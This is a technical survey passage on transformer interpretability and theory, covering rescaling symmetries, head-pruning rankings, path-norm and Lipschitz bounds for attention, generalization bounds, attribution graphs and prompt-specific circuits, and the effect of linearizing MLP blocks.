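In a gated MLP, each neuron outputs SiLU(z) · u, which a *down projection* writes to the residual stream. Doubling the weights that produce u (the *up projection*) and halving the down projection leaves the MLP's output unchanged. The weights that produce z cannot be rescaled this way. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, attributes this to the activation function not being positively homogeneous. Doubling z from 1 to 2 more than doubles SiLU(z), from 0.73 to 1.76, so halving u does not cancel the increase.

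These symmetries make the size of a single weight, or of its gradient, a poor measure of the weight's importance. If a head has one value weight v and one output weight o, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in their product, then the gradient for each weight is the other weight, as in the two-weight ReLU network.

| Weights (v, o) | Product | Length of the gradient | Weight × gradient, for each weight |
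|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| (20, 0.1) | 2 | 20.0 | 2 |

Both heads do the same thing, but the second has a gradient nine times as long. Multiplying each weight by its gradient removes the difference. The path-magnitude score for pruning also multiplies each weight by a derivative, but uses the derivative of the path norm instead of the loss.

Kim proves that if every head can be rescaled independently and has nonzero gradients, the heads can be rescaled to produce any ranking by gradient length. Kim also rescaled the heads of trained models, checked that their predictions stayed the same, and compared the rankings. In 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. In the most extreme pruning test, removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier left it with 51% accuracy with the original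 weights and 95% with the rescaled ones. The two lists of heads differed in only four places.

Kim chose the rescalings to expose the problem. In eight public models, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired matrices, so ordinary training seems to leave the scales fairly even. But some compression methods deliberately rescale weights before pruning. Even mild rescaling of the value and output matrices led to a post-pruning accuracy gap of 18 percentage points on one task, but less than one point on another.

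Three alternatives selected the same heads before and after rescaling in every test: measuring the effect of removing each head, multiplying the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient, and balancing the matrices before computing gradients. As Kim points out, consistent choices are not necessarily good ones, and removing the selected heads can still reduce accuracy.

### Why path norms do not cover attention

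Gonon and colleagues exclude attention from their path-norm results. Their proof rescales the weights, so it needs positively homogeneous activation functions. They suggest that the proof could extend to the leaky ReLU, but it doesn't cover SiLU, which is not positively homogeneous.

Softmax isn't positively homogeneous either. It turns the scores (0, 1) into the attention weights 0.27 and 0.73. Doubling the scores gives 0.12 and 0.88, which still add up to 1 but are less even.

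A further obstacle to a Lipschitz bound for attention is that each score is a product of two parts of the input, and attention then multiplies the resulting weights by the input again. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Softmax alone does have one, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output changes by at most half as much as the scores.

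An example with three tokens shows why. Their values are 0, s and −s, and the score for each pair is the product of their values. The first token's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens and outputs their average, 0. If its value rises slightly, its attention shifts towards s, and its output rises (2s² + 1)/3 times as fast as its value. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

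Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the sequence length and the size of the inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) divides the attention scores by the number of entries in a query vector instead of the square root of that number. Attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its inputs have unit norm, but the bound grows for larger inputs.

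In most language models, normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but it can itself be very steep. Without a small constant in the denominator, RMSNorm turns (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) into opposite vectors of length 1.4.

Kim and colleagues instead propose a version of attention that computes scores from the distance between query and key vectors and uses the same matrix to produce both. If changes are measured by their largest coordinate, its Lipschitz bound grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

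### A bound on the value paths

Path products can still give an upper bound on the size of a transformer's output, because attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1. We derive the bound below from that fact, and it is not a published theorem.

Let M = OV for one head, and let B be the largest absolute entry of the residual stream at any position. Coordinate r of the head's output at position i is

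h(i, r) = Σ a(i, j) · [ Σ M(r, s) · x(j, s) ], with the outer sum over positions j and the inner sum over coordinates s.

At every position, the bracket is at most B · Σ |M(r, s)| in absolute value. The head takes a weighted average of the brackets, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So for every attention pattern,

|h(i, r)| ≤ B · Σ |M(r, s)|, with the sum over coordinates s.

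The one-pass method for path norms still works with several layers. It puts a 1 in every coordinate at every position and replaces each entry of each head's M with its absolute value. All positions then carry the same vector, so averaging over positions has no effect and the result doesn't depend on the attention pattern. Multiplying this result by the largest absolute entry of the embeddings gives a bound on the output.

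Path norms can handle ordinary MLPs by using the absolute values of their weights, because the gates of ReLU, SiLU and GELU lie between 0 and 1. They cannot handle gated MLPs or normalization this way, because those operations multiply or divide one signal by another.

In the earlier example with embeddings 2 and 1, the head's product is 2 and the neuron's is −0.5. The pass gives 1 + 2 = 3 after attention and 3 + 0.5 · 3 = 4.5 after the neuron. The bound is 4.5 · 2 = 9, and the actual output is 2.25. Over all attention patterns, the output ranges only from 1.5 to 2.5. Much of the gap comes from the neuron, which subtracts half the signal but is treated in the bound as adding half. In a deep model, ignoring such cancellation would probably make the bound enormous, as it does for the path norm of ResNet-18.

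The bound does not limit how quickly the attention pattern can change. In the example, moving all the attention from the second token to the first raises the output from 1.5 to 2.5. Only the query and key matrices, not the value–output product, can keep a tiny change in the prompt from causing that shift.

This bound can also change under a symmetry of transformers. In a model with RMSNorm, rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it leaves the function unchanged, provided the norm has no separate weight for each coordinate. But the rotation can change the absolute values of the entries of M. For example, the matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) has absolute row sums of 1.41. In rotated coordinates, its rows are (1, 0) and (0, −1), and its absolute row sums are 1.

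Multiplying out each path from token to logit before taking absolute values would avoid this problem. But an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, combinations of heads to multiply out.

### Norms in generalization bounds for transformers

Published generalization bounds for transformers limit the norm of each weight matrix separately. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) compares its bound with earlier ones by Edelman and colleagues (2022) and by Trauger and Tewari (2024). In the table, L is the number of layers and C is the most one layer can amplify a change.

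| Bound | Measure of each matrix | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | sum of the columns' Euclidean lengths | C^L · L^(3/2) |
| Trauger and Tewari | sum of the absolute entries | C^L · L^(3/2) |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | sum of the singular values raised to the power p | C^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^((2p+2)/(p+2)) |

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its main directions. With p = 2, the measure is the sum of squared weights, and with p = 0 it is the rank. Sakai and Imaizumi allow a different p for each matrix, chosen after training. For C = 2 and 24 layers, the factor C^L is about 17 million. Setting p = 1 reduces it to 2⁸ = 256.

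In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) also use either the sum of absolute entries or the rank. They bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model is than the best possible one. Apart from a term for how well the model class can fit the task, their bound shrinks roughly as 1/m for m training examples, instead of 1/√m.

Both 2026 papers treat the query–key product as one matrix, so rescaling queries against keys does not affect their bounds. Otherwise, these bounds resemble the products of layer norms used for ReLU networks more than they resemble path norms, because they account for each layer's worst case separately. The blocks that Sakai and Imaizumi analyse have a single head and no skip connections, so there is no residual stream to expand into paths. In tests on small BERT models, the main factor in their bound grew more slowly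 with depth and width than the main factor in Edelman and colleagues' bound. The tests did not compare the bounds with actual generalization errors.

### Explaining the attention weights

The main objection to freezing gates is that it leaves unexplained why each gate has its value. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" token but does not explain why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless". Their interventions also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain the attention either.

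Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to attention scores. A score is the inner product of a query and a key, so if the residual streams at both positions are sums of features, the score before softmax is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (activation of query feature) · (activation of key feature) · (weight of the pair),

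plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. In the simplest case, the weight of the pair is another fixed product, which combines the two features' directions with the query–key matrix. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score, which multiplies the token's attention weight relative to the others by e³, or about 20.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. To avoid tracking long chains of heads, they use features of the residual stream at every layer. Several heads in the same layer can then contribute to an edge, but no edge passes through a chain of heads in different layers. However, this choice makes edges through MLP blocks nonlinear.

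In the example, some heads first copy to the "Sally" token the information that "Aunt" came before it. They do so because features for a first name interact with features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because that token now has features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the attention scores of about 3% to 10% of the heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead.

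This experiment also shows how gates respond to an intervention. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by attending to it instead. Freezing attention can therefore make a few heads seem more important than they are.

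The method explains attention scores, not attention weights. A token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens the query can attend to, and researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand.

### Circuits for single prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include this competition. Their method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends from one token to another and works as follows:

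1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads, MLP blocks and embeddings.
2. Split each output along the singular directions of the head's query–key matrix. Each piece is a possible signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after softmax.
4. Remove the strongest signals one at a time, recomputing the weight, until it falls below a threshold.

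The removed signals form the explanation. Repeating the procedure for the heads that sent them builds a circuit for one prompt. A signal that raises every token's score equally is not part of the explanation, because it leaves the attention weights unchanged. The singular directions come from the query–key product, so they do not depend on how that product is factored into two matrices.

The circuits for Gemma-2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 connections on sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. An earlier version of the method gave 688 nodes and 7,086 connections.

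Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description matched the signal's strongest examples better than random text. Passing this test means only that the description is better than chance, and 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The circuits varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 they depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia they depended more on the wording. Across four languages, the models used many of the same components but often sent different signals between them. A single circuit for a whole task can hide these differences. However, ACC++ does not explain the MLP gates, because every connection in its circuits leads to an attention head.

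### Testing circuits when the gates can change

Removing part of a network can switch gates elsewhere, so researchers need to test circuits in the original model with all its gates free to switch, as Arora and colleagues did.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the squared error was already about 40% of the size of the effect, and the differences grew over later layers.

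The frozen gates are only one possible cause, since the transcoder also makes errors. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in effect sizes comes from how normalization is treated. Whatever the cause, the graphs are more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

### How much the MLP gates matter

If an MLP's gates changed little between prompts, one linear map could replace the whole block. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested this by fitting a linear map to each block and measuring the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The table shows the rise from replacing a single block.

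| Model | Cheapest block tested | Costliest block tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out the first block, where Balogh calls the damage catastrophic. In most middle blocks of the GPT-2 models and Pythia-2.8B, the changing gates do little to improve the predictions on average.

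The gates matter a lot for a small number of tokens, which the average does not show. In a middle block of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by a median of 0.003 per token, but by at least 0.45 for one token in twenty. Balogh listed the words for which the nonlinear block seemed necessary in one set of Wikipedia articles, but the pattern almost disappeared for the same words in other articles and in fiction. Whether changing gates were necessary depended on context, and even classifiers that used the context predicted it only slightly better than chance.

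Small errors in several blocks also combine into a large one. Replacing any one of 12 middle blocks in GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases multiplied, replacing all 12 would raise perplexity by about 34%, but the actual increase was 246%. Further training reduced the increase to 72%.

With enough further training, a version with four linear blocks had 13.5% lower perplexity than the original model, which Balogh takes as evidence that the original blocks were harmful. But ordinary fine-tuning of the unchanged model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the extra training. A version that could switch between the linear map and the original block lowered perplexity by 17.3%.

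These results support using fixed products as a good approximation within a single middle block, but not across a whole model. They come from fairly small models with ordinary MLPs, and Balogh did not test the gated MLPs common in current models. Replacing MLP blocks with linear maps also does not show how much the attention weights vary.
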